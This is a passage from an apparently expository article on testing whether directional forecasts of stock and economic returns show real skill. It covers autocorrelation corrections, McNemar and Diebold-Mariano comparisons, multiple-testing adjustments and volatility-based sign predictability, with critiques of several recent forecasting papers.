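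Rare calls can provide strong evidence if there are enough of them. The forecaster in the previous section who said "down" ten times and was right every time has an exact p-value of 0.04%, compared with 8% for the running forecaster, despite only half the timing score. The p-value indicates how hard a record is to explain by luck, but it doesn't measure how many falls the forecaster would help someone avoid.

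### Persistent signs and overlapping horizons

All of these tests assume that each period is an independent trial. Economic data often violate this assumption, because growth, inflation and interest rates stay high or low for long stretches. If the forecasts also come in long runs, one chance overlap between a run of forecasts and a run of outcomes produces a series of hits, each of which the test counts as separate evidence.

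The damage depends on both series. Let $\rho_x(j)$ be the correlation between the forecaster's calls $j$ periods apart, and $\rho_y(j)$ the same for outcomes. If calls and outcomes are unrelated to each other, persistence multiplies the true variance of the numerator of the test by about

$$1 + 2\sum_{j \geq 1} \rho_x(j)\,\rho_y(j)$$

If the signs of either the forecasts or the outcomes are uncorrelated over time, the product of their autocorrelations is zero at every lag and the ordinary test works. The signs of daily share returns are only weakly correlated over time, so the test usually works for forecasts of the next day's direction, even if the forecaster rarely changes the call.

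Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) simulated how often the tests find skill where none exists. They generated pairs of unrelated series, converted each series to two categories and ran each test 2,000 times at the 5% level, so a sound test would find skill in about 5% of runs. The table shows the results for their 1992 test and for a corrected version that adds earlier values of both series to the regression.

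| Autocorrelation of the series | 1992 test, 100 periods | 1992 test, 1,000 periods | Corrected test, 100 periods | Corrected test, 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8% | 5.1% | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 10.3% | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| 0.8 | 23.5% | 24.6% | 5.8% | 5.6% |

With an autocorrelation (the correlation between one value and the next) of 0.8, the uncorrected test wrongly indicates skill about a quarter of the time. This rate is no lower with 1,000 periods than with 100. When both series are equally persistent, the variance formula gives similar false rejection rates, about 8% for an autocorrelation of 0.5 and 23% for 0.8. Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2014), in *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation*, also found in simulations that the chi-squared test, Fisher's exact test and the Pesaran-Timmermann test reject far too often when the data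 are serially correlated. An exact test doesn't prevent this, because its calculation is exact only for independent draws.

Overlapping horizons make outcomes persistent even when the underlying returns are not. Suppose someone forecasts every day whether a share price will be higher in 20 trading days. Today's outcome and tomorrow's share 19 of their 20 daily returns, so they nearly always have the same sign. The forecasts tend to be persistent too, because the data behind them change little from one day to the next. If the forecasts are as persistent as the outcomes, the variance formula gives a factor of about 7.7. A record of 1,000 daily forecasts then carries about as much information as 130 independent ones, and the standard error of the hit rate rises from about 1.5 percentage points to more than four. For forecasts with no skill, a two-sided test at a nominal 5% level that ignored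 the overlap would show a hit rate significantly better or worse than chance nearly half the time.

The correction can change conclusions about real forecasts. In the same paper, Pesaran and Timmermann examined US growth forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1992 and mid-2005. They compared the range of growth that participants thought most likely with the range that occurred. For growth in the current year, the 1992 test showed strong evidence of skill whether they divided growth into two, three or four ranges. Once they allowed for persistence, the evidence held up only with four ranges. The two-range result, based on whether growth was above or below 3%, was no longer significant.

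### Remedies

The corrected test in the table starts from the regression of outcomes on calls. If the errors persist from one period to the next, adding the previous outcome and the previous call to the regression absorbs the persistence:

$$y_t = \alpha + \beta x_t + \gamma y_{t-1} + \delta x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is 1 for a rise and $x_t$ is 1 for an "up" call. The test is whether $\beta$ is zero, meaning that today's call doesn't help predict today's outcome once yesterday's values are taken into account. The test can include more lags if the persistence lasts longer. Pesaran and Timmermann's version, published in 2009, handles any number of categories.

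The correction makes real skill harder to detect when the series is autocorrelated. In simulations with weak but real skill and 500 periods, the corrected test detected the skill 82% of the time when the series had no autocorrelation, but only 43% of the time when the autocorrelation was 0.8. The uncorrected test detected it 72% of the time in the second case, but it also rejects the null hypothesis about a quarter of the time when there is no skill.

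Another option is to keep the simple regression and change the standard error. The Newey-West method adds the estimated correlations between regression errors to the variance, giving less weight to longer lags. With 20-day overlapping outcomes, it should include at least 19 lags. In the 2006 simulations with an autocorrelation of 0.8, these standard errors reduced false rejections from about 25%, but only to between 10% and 15% in the smaller samples. Combining them with the lagged variables worked best.

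These simulations used series whose persistence fades gradually, whereas the correlation from overlapping windows drops to zero once the windows no longer overlap. Elsinger's *Serial Correlation in Contingency Tables* covers both patterns and finds that a simple adjustment to the chi-squared statistic works reasonably well for either. For small samples, Bürgi's *Assessing the accuracy of directional forecasts* (2025) proposes another test, which balances false alarms and missed skill better than existing tests in simulations.

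A block bootstrap requires no formula for the variance. Liu and colleagues apply it to the 1992 test. They cut the record into blocks of, say, ten consecutive periods, keeping each forecast paired with its outcome, and draw blocks at random with replacement until they have a new record of the original length. They then compute the statistic for the new record, subtracting the original gap between $H$ and $H_{\text{ind}}$ so that the artificial records have no skill on average. After several hundred repetitions, the p-value is the share of artificial statistics that are larger than the real one. Because the blocks stay intact, the new records preserve runs in the data, provided the blocks are longer than the runs.

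Their simulations show that the bootstrap helps in small samples, but not how well it handles persistence, because the unpredictable returns in them were independent or varied only in volatility. With 250 independent returns that drifted upwards, the 1992 test rejected a true null hypothesis 1.2% of the time at the 5% level, probably because the forecasts were nearly always "up". The bootstrap with blocks of 15 periods rejected it 4.7% of the time. It also detected real predictability more often, 40% of the time compared with 29% for the 1992 test, with 1,000 returns and blocks of five.

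The crudest remedy is to keep only every twentieth forecast, so that the forecast periods no longer overlap. The remaining periods are close to independent, so any of the standard tests will do, but 1,000 daily forecasts become 50, and the result may depend on which day the count starts.

### Testing the series instead of the forecaster

A forecast can fail every one of these tests although the direction of the series is predictable, because the forecaster may have used the wrong information or used it badly. Hong and Chung (2003), in *Are the Directions of Stock Price Changes Predictable?*, therefore test the series itself, without any forecast. Their null hypothesis is that the probability of a return above some threshold $c$ is the same whatever the past returns were:

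$$P(y_t > c \mid \text{past returns}) = P(y_t > c)$$

With $c$ at zero, the test concerns the plain sign of the return. With a larger $c$, it concerns only large rises. The test doesn't assume a particular model and covers any kind of dependence on past returns, at many lags together, with less weight on the more distant ones. Follow-up tests are used to identify the source of the dependence, such as the direction, level or volatility of past returns.

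They applied the tests to daily returns above the riskless rate on five US share indices, among them the Dow Jones and the S&P 500, and found overwhelming evidence that the direction was predictable. The evidence was stronger for large moves than for the plain sign. The direction and level of past returns helped to predict the future direction at any threshold, while past volatility helped only with large moves. (Changes in volatility can make signs predictable even if average returns are not.)

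A rejection here is evidence about the market and doesn't show that any forecaster has skill. It also doesn't show how much better than chance the best forecast could be, because even a very slight dependence can be statistically significant in a long daily series. Hong and Chung therefore built forecasting models from past returns and tested them on later data, where they found significant directional skill.

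## When is a gap of one percentage point meaningless?

Even a forecaster whose true hit rate never changes will score differently on different samples. For $n$ independent periods, the standard error of a hit rate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{H(1-H)}{n}}$$

Near 50%, the standard error of a hit rate is 50 percentage points divided by $\sqrt{n}$. With 2,500 periods, about ten years of trading days, it is one point. A forecaster who tosses a coin would score between 48% and 52% about 95% of the time, so a score of 51% is very weak evidence of skill. Shorter records are less precise. Chen tested XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, on 799 trading days and reports a hit rate of 58.45% with a 95% interval from 54.9% to 62.1%.

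In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a hit rate has to be 1.96 standard errors away from 50%. For a gap $g$ this requires

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{g^2}$$

periods, so an observed 51% becomes significant only after about 9,600 periods, or 38 years of daily forecasts.

Even 9,600 periods are too few to rely on, because a forecaster with a true hit rate of 51% will score below 51% about half the time, and the test will then miss the skill. Researchers often plan for a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance that the test detects a real effect. Replacing 1.96 in the formula with 1.96 + 0.84 gives the number of periods needed for that power.

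| Hit rate | Periods for an observed rate to be significant | Periods to detect a true rate with 80% power | The same in years of daily forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 9,600 | 19,600 | 78 |
| 52% | 2,400 | 4,900 | 19 |
| 53% | 1,070 | 2,200 | 9 |
| 55% | 380 | 780 | 3 |

When a sample is too small to detect an edge reliably, the significant results also exaggerate that edge. With 2,500 periods, a forecaster with a true hit rate of 51% has about a 17% chance of passing the test, and passes only by scoring about 52% or more (or, very rarely, 48% or less). A passing score of 52% or more therefore makes the forecaster's edge over 50% look at least about twice as large as it is.

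### Two forecasters on the same periods

Researchers more often want to know whether one model beats another, and they usually test both on the same periods. Suppose forecasters A and B both predict the direction of a share index on 2,000 days:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 740 | 310 | 1,050 |
| A wrong | 290 | 660 | 950 |
| Total | 1,030 | 970 | 2,000 |

A has a hit rate of 52.5% and B has 51.5%. The 740 days when both were right add equally to the two hit rates, and the 660 days when both were wrong add nothing to either. The whole gap comes from the 600 discordant pairs. Write $b$ for the days when only A was right and $c$ for the days when only B was right. Then

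$$H_A - H_B = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{310-290}{2000} = 0.01$$

If the two forecasters are equally good, each discordant day is as likely to favour A as B. The count $b$ then behaves like the number of heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin, with a mean of $(b+c)/2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b+c}/2$. Subtracting the mean from $b$ and dividing by the standard deviation gives

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{20}{\sqrt{600}} = 0.82$$

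This is McNemar's test, published in 1947. The p-value is 0.41, so two equally good forecasters who disagreed this often would end up at least one point apart in about four samples out of ten. Once the days when both forecasters were right or both were wrong are dropped, the calculation is the same as in the sign test for a zero median that Diebold and Lopez (1995) describe in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*.

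If $D$ is the share of periods on which exactly one forecaster is right, a gap $g$ is significant when the number of periods reaches

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times D}{g^2}$$

In the example $D$ is 30%, so a one-point gap would need about 11,500 days of data, or 46 years, to be statistically significant. Detecting a true one-point gap with 80% power would take about 23,500 days.

When two forecasters rarely disagree, a one-point gap can be significant in a much shorter record. In the table of corrected measures, two forecasters each differed from "always up" by one point over 1,000 periods. The running forecaster's 400 disagreements with "always up" split 195 to 205, which gives a p-value of 0.62. The rare caller's ten disagreements split ten to nothing, which would happen between two equal forecasters only about once in 500 samples. (With fewer than about 25 discordant pairs, it is safer to calculate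 the probability from the binomial distribution than to use the z-statistic.)

McNemar's test and the Pesaran-Timmermann test can lead to opposite conclusions. In Chen's study, LightGBM was right on only two more days than "always up" and disagreed with it on 632 of the 799 days (calculated from the published figures), so McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.94. The Pesaran-Timmermann statistic for the same forecasts is about 3.0, which is strong evidence that they are related to the outcomes.

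Papers seldom report the number of discordant pairs, but readers can sometimes work it out. Chen's random forest, another model made of decision trees, scored 61.20% to XGBoost's 58.45%, a lead of 22 days. Chen gives a McNemar statistic of 3.150 and a p-value of 0.076, so even a lead of 2.75 points over more than three years of trading was not significant at the 5% level. Many programs calculate the statistic by subtracting one from the lead, as a correction for small samples, then squaring the result and dividing by the number of discordant pairs. If Chen's did, the two models disagreed on $21^2 / 3.150 = 140$ days, which split 81 to 59. The same formula also gives whole numbers for Chen's two other McNemar tests, which suggests that it is the right one.

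### The Diebold-Mariano test

Economists usually compare forecasts with the Diebold-Mariano test, which uses a loss to measure how bad each error is. Squared error is the most common loss, but Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, designed the test for many kinds, including asymmetric ones. For each period, the researcher subtracts one forecaster's loss from the other's, then tests whether the average difference is zero. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe the test as essentially a robust t-statistic.

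To apply it to direction, count a wrong call as a loss of one and a right call as zero. B's loss minus A's is then +1 on the 310 days when only A was right, −1 on the 290 days when only B was right, and zero on the rest. The mean is 0.01 and the variance is 0.30 − 0.01², or 0.2999, so

$$DM = \frac{0.01}{\sqrt{0.2999/2000}} = 0.817$$

McNemar's statistic is 0.816 to three digits. The Diebold-Mariano statistic differs only in subtracting the square of the observed gap from the variance, which hardly matters when the gap is small. Its practical advantage is that its standard error can allow for serial correlation, for instance when forecast horizons overlap.

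The same forecasts can give a different result under a different loss. When Chen compared the random forest with XGBoost on squared price errors, the Diebold-Mariano statistic was 3.66 (p < 0.001). The random forest was clearly better at predicting the price, but its lead in predicting direction could still be luck.

Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, stresses that the Diebold-Mariano test was meant to compare forecasts, not models. The difference matters for neural networks, whose forecasts vary from one training run to the next. Neither the Diebold-Mariano test nor McNemar's test accounts for this variation, so a significant lead in one run might not recur in another.

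### Insignificant does not mean equal

In the 2,000-day example, the one-point gap has a standard error of 1.2 points, so its 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +3.4 points. The data are compatible with B being slightly better or with A being more than three points better. If A's true lead were exactly one point, McNemar's test on 2,000 days would detect it only about 13% of the time. A p-value of 0.41 is therefore poor evidence that the two are equal. A researcher who drops A because its lead "was not significant" may be giving up a real advantage.

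Showing that two forecasters are practically equal requires a different test. The researcher decides in advance the largest difference that would not matter, say one point either way, and then checks whether the whole 90% interval for the gap lies inside that range. If two equally good forecasters disagree on 30% of days, the test needs about 25,700 days of data to have an 80% chance of showing that they are practically equal. In a typical study, then, a one-point gap is evidence neither that one model is better nor that the two are equally good.

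### Many stocks on the same day

Studies of individual shares would avoid these limits if all their forecasts were independent. For example, 500 stocks over 250 days give 125,000 forecasts. The standard error would then be 0.14 points, and a hit rate of 51% would be seven standard errors above 50%.

But shares tend to rise and fall together, so a forecaster who is right about one stock on a given day is more likely to be right about others. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between hits on two stocks on the same day. With $m$ stocks and $T$ days, the variance of the hit rate is

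$$\frac{H(1-H)}{mT}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. Even if $\rho$ is only 0.05, with 500 stocks the factor is 1 + 499 × 0.05, or about 26. The 125,000 forecasts then carry as much information as about 4,800 independent ones. The standard error rises to 0.72 points, so a 51% hit rate is only 1.4 standard errors above 50%.

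Adding more stocks provides little extra information. As $m$ grows, each day's forecasts approach the information in $1/\rho$ independent forecasts, which is 20 here. Forecasting 5,000 stocks over the same 250 days would give as much information as about 5,000 independent forecasts, only slightly more than the 4,800 from 500 stocks. Forecasting the original 500 for a second year would double the information.

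The size of $\rho$ depends on the calls as well as on the market. If about half the calls are "up" and half "down", a broad rally makes some right and others wrong, which keeps the correlation low. If nearly every call is "up", the hits are as correlated as the signs of the returns. For normally distributed returns with a correlation of 0.3, the correlation between signs is about 0.19, and 500 stocks over 250 days would then be equivalent to only about 1,300 independent forecasts.

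In one of the largest recent comparisons, *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) tested forecasts of next-day returns on 18 million combinations of US stock and day between 2001 and 2023. Chronos, an Amazon forecasting model that they retrained from scratch on financial data, predicted the direction correctly 51.36% of the time. CatBoost, a model made of decision trees, did so 51.16% of the time.

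Suppose, for illustration, that the two models disagreed on 30% of forecasts. If every forecast were independent, a lead of 0.2 points would be more than 15 standard errors. But there were about 3,100 stocks a day, and if the daily differences between the models had a correlation of 0.01 across stocks, the lead would be only 2.7 standard errors. With a correlation of 0.05, it would be 1.2, too small to rule out luck.

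A researcher can deal with this without estimating $\rho$, by averaging the difference between the two models' losses across all stocks on each day and then applying the Diebold-Mariano test to the series of daily averages. Each day then counts once, however many stocks it includes. Rahimikia and colleagues use this method to compare the squared errors of their benchmark models. The same method would test a gap in hit rates if right-or-wrong loss replaced squared errors.

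### The best of many models

A second way to overstate significance is to try many models and report the best. Over 2,000 days, a model without skill has an expected hit rate of 50%, with a standard error of 1.1 points. If 20 such models are independent, the highest hit rate among them averages 50% plus 1.87 standard errors, or 52.1%. The table shows how this average changes with the number of models, and how likely at least one is to pass an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level.

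| Independent models without skill | Average hit rate of the best | Chance that at least one looks significant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 5% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 23% |
| 20 | 52.1% | 64% |
| 100 | 52.8% | 99% |

Models trained on similar data make similar predictions, which reduces the effect. If the 20 models' hits had a pairwise correlation of 0.4, the best model would average about 51.6%. That is 1.6 points above 50%, still more than the one-point gap that many comparisons treat as an improvement.

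The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 models, each must pass at the 0.25% level instead of 5%, which raises the required hit rate over 2,000 days from 51.8% to 53.1%. Holm's version is slightly less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first failure.

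*A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (Saidd, 2026) ranked nine neural-network designs by forecast error on 12 currencies, cryptocurrencies and share indices. After Holm's correction, 33 of the 36 pairwise differences remained significant. But the networks' mean hit rate was 50.08%, so they had almost no ability to predict direction, even though their forecast errors clearly differed. Each asset had about 4,500 test periods, which gives a single hit rate a standard error of at least 0.75 points, so a one-point lead on one asset could easily be due to chance.

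Such corrections would also remove some of the successes that researchers report. In *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026), most models, including some of the top-ranked ones, failed to show a significant improvement over a random walk. Among the exceptions were Chronos on Amazon shares and a model called Moirai on Google shares, each with a p-value of 0.042. A Bonferroni correction for only two tests would require 0.025.

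Bonferroni's correction is too strict when models are closely related, because 20 near-copies of one model don't amount to 20 separate chances. The economist Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, accounts for this. The researcher first calculates each model's average advantage over a benchmark such as "always up" and notes the largest. The researcher then resamples the record with a block bootstrap, keeping all the models' results for each day together, and subtracts each model's original advantage from its advantage in the resampled record. This simulates a case in which no model is truly better than the benchmark, so the largest remaining advantage is what the best model could achieve by luck. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of simulated samples in which the largest advantage exceeds the one in the real data.

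The reality check tests only the best model, and it is valid only if the researcher includes every model tried, not just those reported in the paper. It has little power when many of the models are very poor, because their noisy results raise the threshold the best one has to exceed.

Researchers who want to find several promising models rather than a single winner can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the results they call significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which the p-value is no more than $0.05 \times k/m$, and counts every result up to that rank as significant. Suppose the four smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Four models look significant without a correction, and only one does with Bonferroni's. Benjamini-Hochberg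 leaves two, because 0.004 is below its threshold of 0.005, while 0.012 and 0.03 are above theirs of 0.0075 and 0.01.

Cheung used this procedure to compare the adapted and original versions of TimesFM over seven horizons and three test periods. The adapted version had significantly smaller forecast errors in 12 of the 21 comparisons on the held-out S&P 500 companies, and in four of 21 on the held-out NASDAQ-100 companies.

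The most convincing way to remove the selection effect is to test on fresh data. A researcher can choose the best of 20 models on one period and test only that model on a later period that nobody has looked at beforehand. Diebold warns that ordinary out-of-sample testing gives much less protection than people assume. It also uses only part of the data, so he recommends comparing models on the full sample with criteria that penalise complexity. Those criteria depend on a likelihood and a count of parameters, so they are hard to apply to large neural networks and ensembles of trees.

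### Rankings in recent papers

*Hybrid Quantum-Classical Ensemble Learning for S&P 500 Directional Prediction* (Weinberg, 2025) trained 35 models and tested them on 286 days. Their hit rates ranged from 44.06% to 57.04%, with a mean of 50.43%. A hit rate over 286 days has a standard error of about three percentage points. If 35 independent models all had a true hit rate of 50.43%, we would expect the worst to score about 44.2% and the best about 56.7%, which is almost exactly the range in the paper. Hit rates would vary less among models that share data than among independent ones, so some of the differences may be real, but the ranking gives little reason to prefer one model to another.

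A vote among the seven best models reached 60.14%, about nine more correct calls than the best single model. Weinberg calls this a significant improvement (p < 0.05 in McNemar's test). A lead of nine gives a p-value that low only if the vote and the best model disagreed on 21 days or fewer. Weinberg reports an average correlation of 0.42 between the selected models' predictions. If all pairs were about equally correlated, the best model would have disagreed with the vote on at least about 40 days, and the p-value would be 0.16 or higher. The paper's 95% interval for the vote, 56.84% to 63.44%, is also too narrow. The method Weinberg names gives 54.4% to 65.6%, and even the narrower interval includes the best single model's 57.04%.

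The choice of the seven models is a larger problem. Weinberg says validation accuracy determined the choice, but the paper describes only training and test periods, and the accuracies in its selection table appear to be test results. If someone took 35 independent models without skill, kept the seven with the most hits over 286 days and combined their votes on those same days, the combined prediction would be right about 59% of the time. Correlation between the models would lower that figure. Even so, 60.14% is weak evidence of skill unless the selection used other data.

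The paper also attributes a 1.5-point rise in the best model's hit rate to features from a simulated quantum circuit, with a p-value of 0.04. Over 286 days, that is about four more correct calls. In the most favorable case, where the new features changed only those four calls, all from wrong to right, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.125.

Van Eijk and Ghosh compared ways of combining analysts' revenue forecasts for 23 large technology companies over 24 quarters, or 552 forecasts per method. A method that minimises squared error had an average hit rate of 79.7%, and one that targets the hit rate directly had 79.2%. The gap is about three hits, and a lead of three cannot have an exact p-value below 0.25.

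Each of these figures is also an average over five settings of a discount factor, which determines how quickly older quarters lose weight, and which method scores higher depends on the setting. The method that targets hits leads by 83.2% to 79.7% without discounting but trails by 75.2% to 78.8% with the heaviest discounting. A third method, which estimates the discount factor from the data, scored 82.4%. Its lead of about 15 hits over the squared-error method would be significant only if their predicted signs differed in at most 58 of the 552 forecasts, and the paper doesn't report how many differed.

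A hit in this study depends on the analysts' consensus, so 50% is not the natural benchmark if companies usually beat that consensus, as they probably did here. A naive forecast that repeated the revenue of the same quarter a year earlier had a hit rate of 28.1%. For growing companies, such a forecast is nearly always below the consensus and so predicts a miss. Taking the opposite side every time would have been right about 72% of the time. Always predicting a beat might have done better still, but Van Eijk and Ghosh didn't test that rule. The companies are also all in one sector, so their surprises are likely to be correlated within each quarter, and the 552 forecasts carry less information than 552 independent ones would.

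Cheung's 128-day results show how little evidence a long horizon can leave. Across the three test periods, McNemar's test had only 3, 10 and 10 discordant pairs on the held-out NASDAQ-100 companies, and 5, 5 and 20 on the S&P 500. The smallest possible p-value is 0.25 with three pairs and 0.0625 with five, so three of the six comparisons could not have been significant at the 5% level. In the others, a model would need to win at least nine of ten pairs or 15 of 20 to reach significance. Even these thresholds are too lenient, because each two-year test period holds only about three separate 128-day windows, and the companies' prices move together within each one.

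## Why can signs be predictable when average returns are not?

The tests described so far need a forecaster who sometimes predicts "down". In 2003 Christoffersen and Diebold showed that the direction of a return can be predictable even if "down" is never the better forecast and the average return never changes.

### Volatility changes the odds of a rise

They assume that the next return has a normal distribution with a constant mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t$ that changes over time. Few economists would dispute the changing volatility, since quiet and turbulent spells in markets tend to last. The probability of a rise is then

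$$P_t = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma_t}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean is 10% and the standard deviation 5%, zero lies two standard deviations below the mean, and the chance of a rise is 98%. If the standard deviation is 15%, zero is only two-thirds of a standard deviation below the mean, and the chance falls to 75%.

A mean of about 0.5% is more realistic for shares over a single month. The table applies the formula to three levels of monthly volatility.

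| Volatility | Chance of a rise | Average size of a rise | Average size of a fall | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 57.9% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 54.0% | 4.2% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 52.0% | 8.2% | 7.8% | 0.5% |

Anyone who can forecast volatility can forecast the chance of a rise, even though the forecast return is 0.5% in every row. In turbulent months, rises are only slightly more common than falls, while in calm months the gap is wider. The moves are larger in turbulent months, so the average return is the same.

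Volatility therefore helps to predict both the sign and the size of a return. The return itself, which is the product of the two, is still unpredictable, so a regression of returns on volatility would have an R-squared of zero.

This effect requires both a nonzero mean and changing volatility. With a zero mean, the formula gives $\Phi(0)$, or 50%, at any level of volatility. With constant volatility, the probability of a positive return may be above 50%, but it doesn't change over time. Christoffersen and Diebold point out that researchers often subtract the average from returns before analysing them, which removes the effect from the data.

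Volatility can help predict whether a return exceeds a nonzero threshold $c$, even if the mean return $\mu$ is close to zero. The probability that the return exceeds $c$ is $\Phi((\mu - c)/\sigma_t)$, which depends heavily on volatility when $c$ is large. This fits Hong and Chung's finding that past volatility helped predict the direction of daily returns only for large moves.

If the skewness (lopsidedness) of a non-normal return distribution changes over time, signs can be predictable even with a zero mean and constant volatility. With a zero mean and negative skewness, for example, rises are more common than falls but smaller on average.

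### Why the effect peaks at two to three months

Over one day, the mean return is tiny compared with the volatility. Christoffersen and Diebold simulated share prices with an average daily return of 0.037% and a standard deviation of 0.77%, which gives a 51.9% chance of a rise on a given day. Halving the volatility raises that chance only to 53.8%, and doubling it lowers the chance to 51.0%.

Over 50 trading days the mean return grows 50-fold and the standard deviation only about sevenfold. If volatility stayed at half its usual level throughout, the chance of a rise would be 75.2%, and at double the usual level it would be 56.7%.

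However, volatility becomes hard to forecast at long horizons. In the simulations, about two-thirds of a departure from normal variance remains after 50 trading days, but only 13% after a year. A forecast for all of next year is therefore nearly the same whether markets are calm or turbulent today.

The two forces balance at horizons of 40 to 60 trading days, where the correlation between the forecast probability and the outcome was highest, though still below 0.1. The peak depends on the assumptions, and less persistent volatility or a lower average return reduced the correlation at every horizon.

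### The S&P 100 and the VIX

Christoffersen and Diebold applied the idea to the S&P 100, an index of large US companies, counting a rise whenever it beat Treasury bills over the next 30 days. For a volatility forecast they used the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply over the same 30 days. With daily data from January 1986 to May 2003, they estimated a logit model, an S-shaped curve that keeps probabilities between zero and one. Their estimates correspond to

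$$P_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-8.70/\text{VIX}_t}}$$

This gives a 70% chance of a rise when the VIX is at 10, 61% at 20 and 55% at 40. Over the whole period the estimated probability ranged from 51%, during the 1987 crash, to 72% in the mid-1990s.

That range is less convincing than it looks. The probabilities come from the same data that Christoffersen and Diebold used to estimate the curve, so they are not forecasts. The curve also has no constant term, so it stays above one half whenever the coefficient is positive. The coefficient of 8.70 is 4.5 standard errors above zero, but an unchanging 60% chance of a rise would also have produced a positive coefficient, so the t-statistic doesn't show that the probability depends on the VIX. Christoffersen and Diebold claimed in their 2003 abstract that sign predictability was "very much present" in US share returns. In their 2006 abstract, they kept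 the theoretical results but dropped that claim.

### Why the hit rate doesn't register it

If the chance of a rise varies between 51% and 72%, the best directional forecast is always "up". A forecaster who knows the exact probability and one who knows only that shares usually rise will therefore make the same calls and have the same hit rate. Both will also have an excess hit rate and a timing score of zero, and there will be no "down" calls for the Henriksson-Merton and Pesaran-Timmermann tests to use. More data would not help, because turning the probability into a call discards the information about how it varies.

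Looking for patterns in the signs themselves doesn't work much better. Tomorrow's sign depends on tomorrow's volatility, which is closely related to today's volatility but hardly at all to today's sign. In the simulations, the correlation between successive signs was small at every horizon. Runs tests, which count how often a series switches between rises and falls, use the same information, so they share this weakness.

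Suppose half of all months are calm, with a 65% chance of a rise, and half are turbulent, with a 55% chance. An uninformed forecaster always puts the chance of a rise at 60%. An informed forecaster knows which kind of month is coming, and might call "up" whenever the probability is above 50%, or only when it is above 60%.

| | Uninformed | Informed, "up" above 50% | Informed, "up" above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
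| Hit rate | 60% | 60% | 55% |
| Timing score | 0 | 0 | 0.104 |
| Brier score | 0.2400 | 0.2375 | 0.2375 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.6730 | 0.6678 | 0.6678 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.500 | 0.552 | 0.552 |

Raising the threshold to 60% produces "down" calls in turbulent months, and these calls are wrong 55% of the time. The hit rate drops by five points, even though the calls now contain information. The last three measures in the table don't depend on the threshold, and all of them distinguish the informed forecaster from the uninformed one.

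### Scores for probabilities

The Brier score is the mean squared error of a probability forecast. With $z_t$ equal to one for a rise and zero for a fall,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(P_t - z_t)^2$$

Lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes overconfidence more severely, since the penalty is infinite if an event the forecaster called impossible happens. Under both scores, forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probability they believe.

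The gains from volatility forecasts are small on either score. Christoffersen and Diebold show that the correlation between a correct probability forecast and the outcome is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } P_t}{\sqrt{\bar{P}(1-\bar{P})}}$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the average probability. The proportional improvement in the Brier score over a constant forecast of $\bar{P}$ is $\rho^2$. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.05/0.49, or 0.102, and the score improves by 1%. The simulations gave a correlation below 0.1 at every horizon, so even a perfect volatility forecaster could expect an improvement of less than 1%.

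Detecting a correlation of 0.1 with 80% power requires about 780 independent periods, which is 130 years of data at a two-month horizon.

### Results on new data

Christoffersen, Diebold and colleagues (2006), in *Direction-of-Change Forecasts Based on Conditional Variance, Skewness and Kurtosis Dynamics*, tested the idea on 17 national and three regional or global share indices. They estimated their models on data from 1980 onwards and forecast the direction of returns between 1994 and mid-2004, updating the estimates over time. The benchmark was the proportion of rises up to the forecast date. One model used volatility forecasts, and an extended version also allowed for skewness and unusually frequent extreme returns.

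On the squared Brier score, the simpler model beat the benchmark in only 12 of the 60 combinations of market and horizon, and the extended model in six (counted from the published table). For US shares, both models improved the score by 3% to 4% at two and three months, as the theory would suggest, but were slightly worse than the benchmark at one month. For the UK at three months, both were more than 12% worse. The test had only 63 two-month periods per market, and the US gains are larger than volatility alone should produce, so some of them are probably due to luck.

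The results look better on a second score, which uses the absolute error $|P_t - z_t|$ instead of its square. The models beat the benchmark on this score in just under half of the cases, though all the gains were very small. Christoffersen and colleagues added it because a few confident mistakes can dominate the squared score. But the absolute score rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes that the chance of a rise is 60% has an expected absolute error of 0.48 if they report 60%, but only 0.40 if they report 100%, so the squared score is the better guide to whether the probabilities were right.

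The models did best in the third of periods with the lowest volatility, where they improved the absolute score in every market except Japan and the Far East. The formula predicts this, because the probability is close to one half when volatility is high. However, the researchers sorted the periods by the volatility that occurred, which nobody knew in advance. They also found that in calm periods the models mostly made the same directional calls as the benchmark, so the hit rates would hardly have differed.

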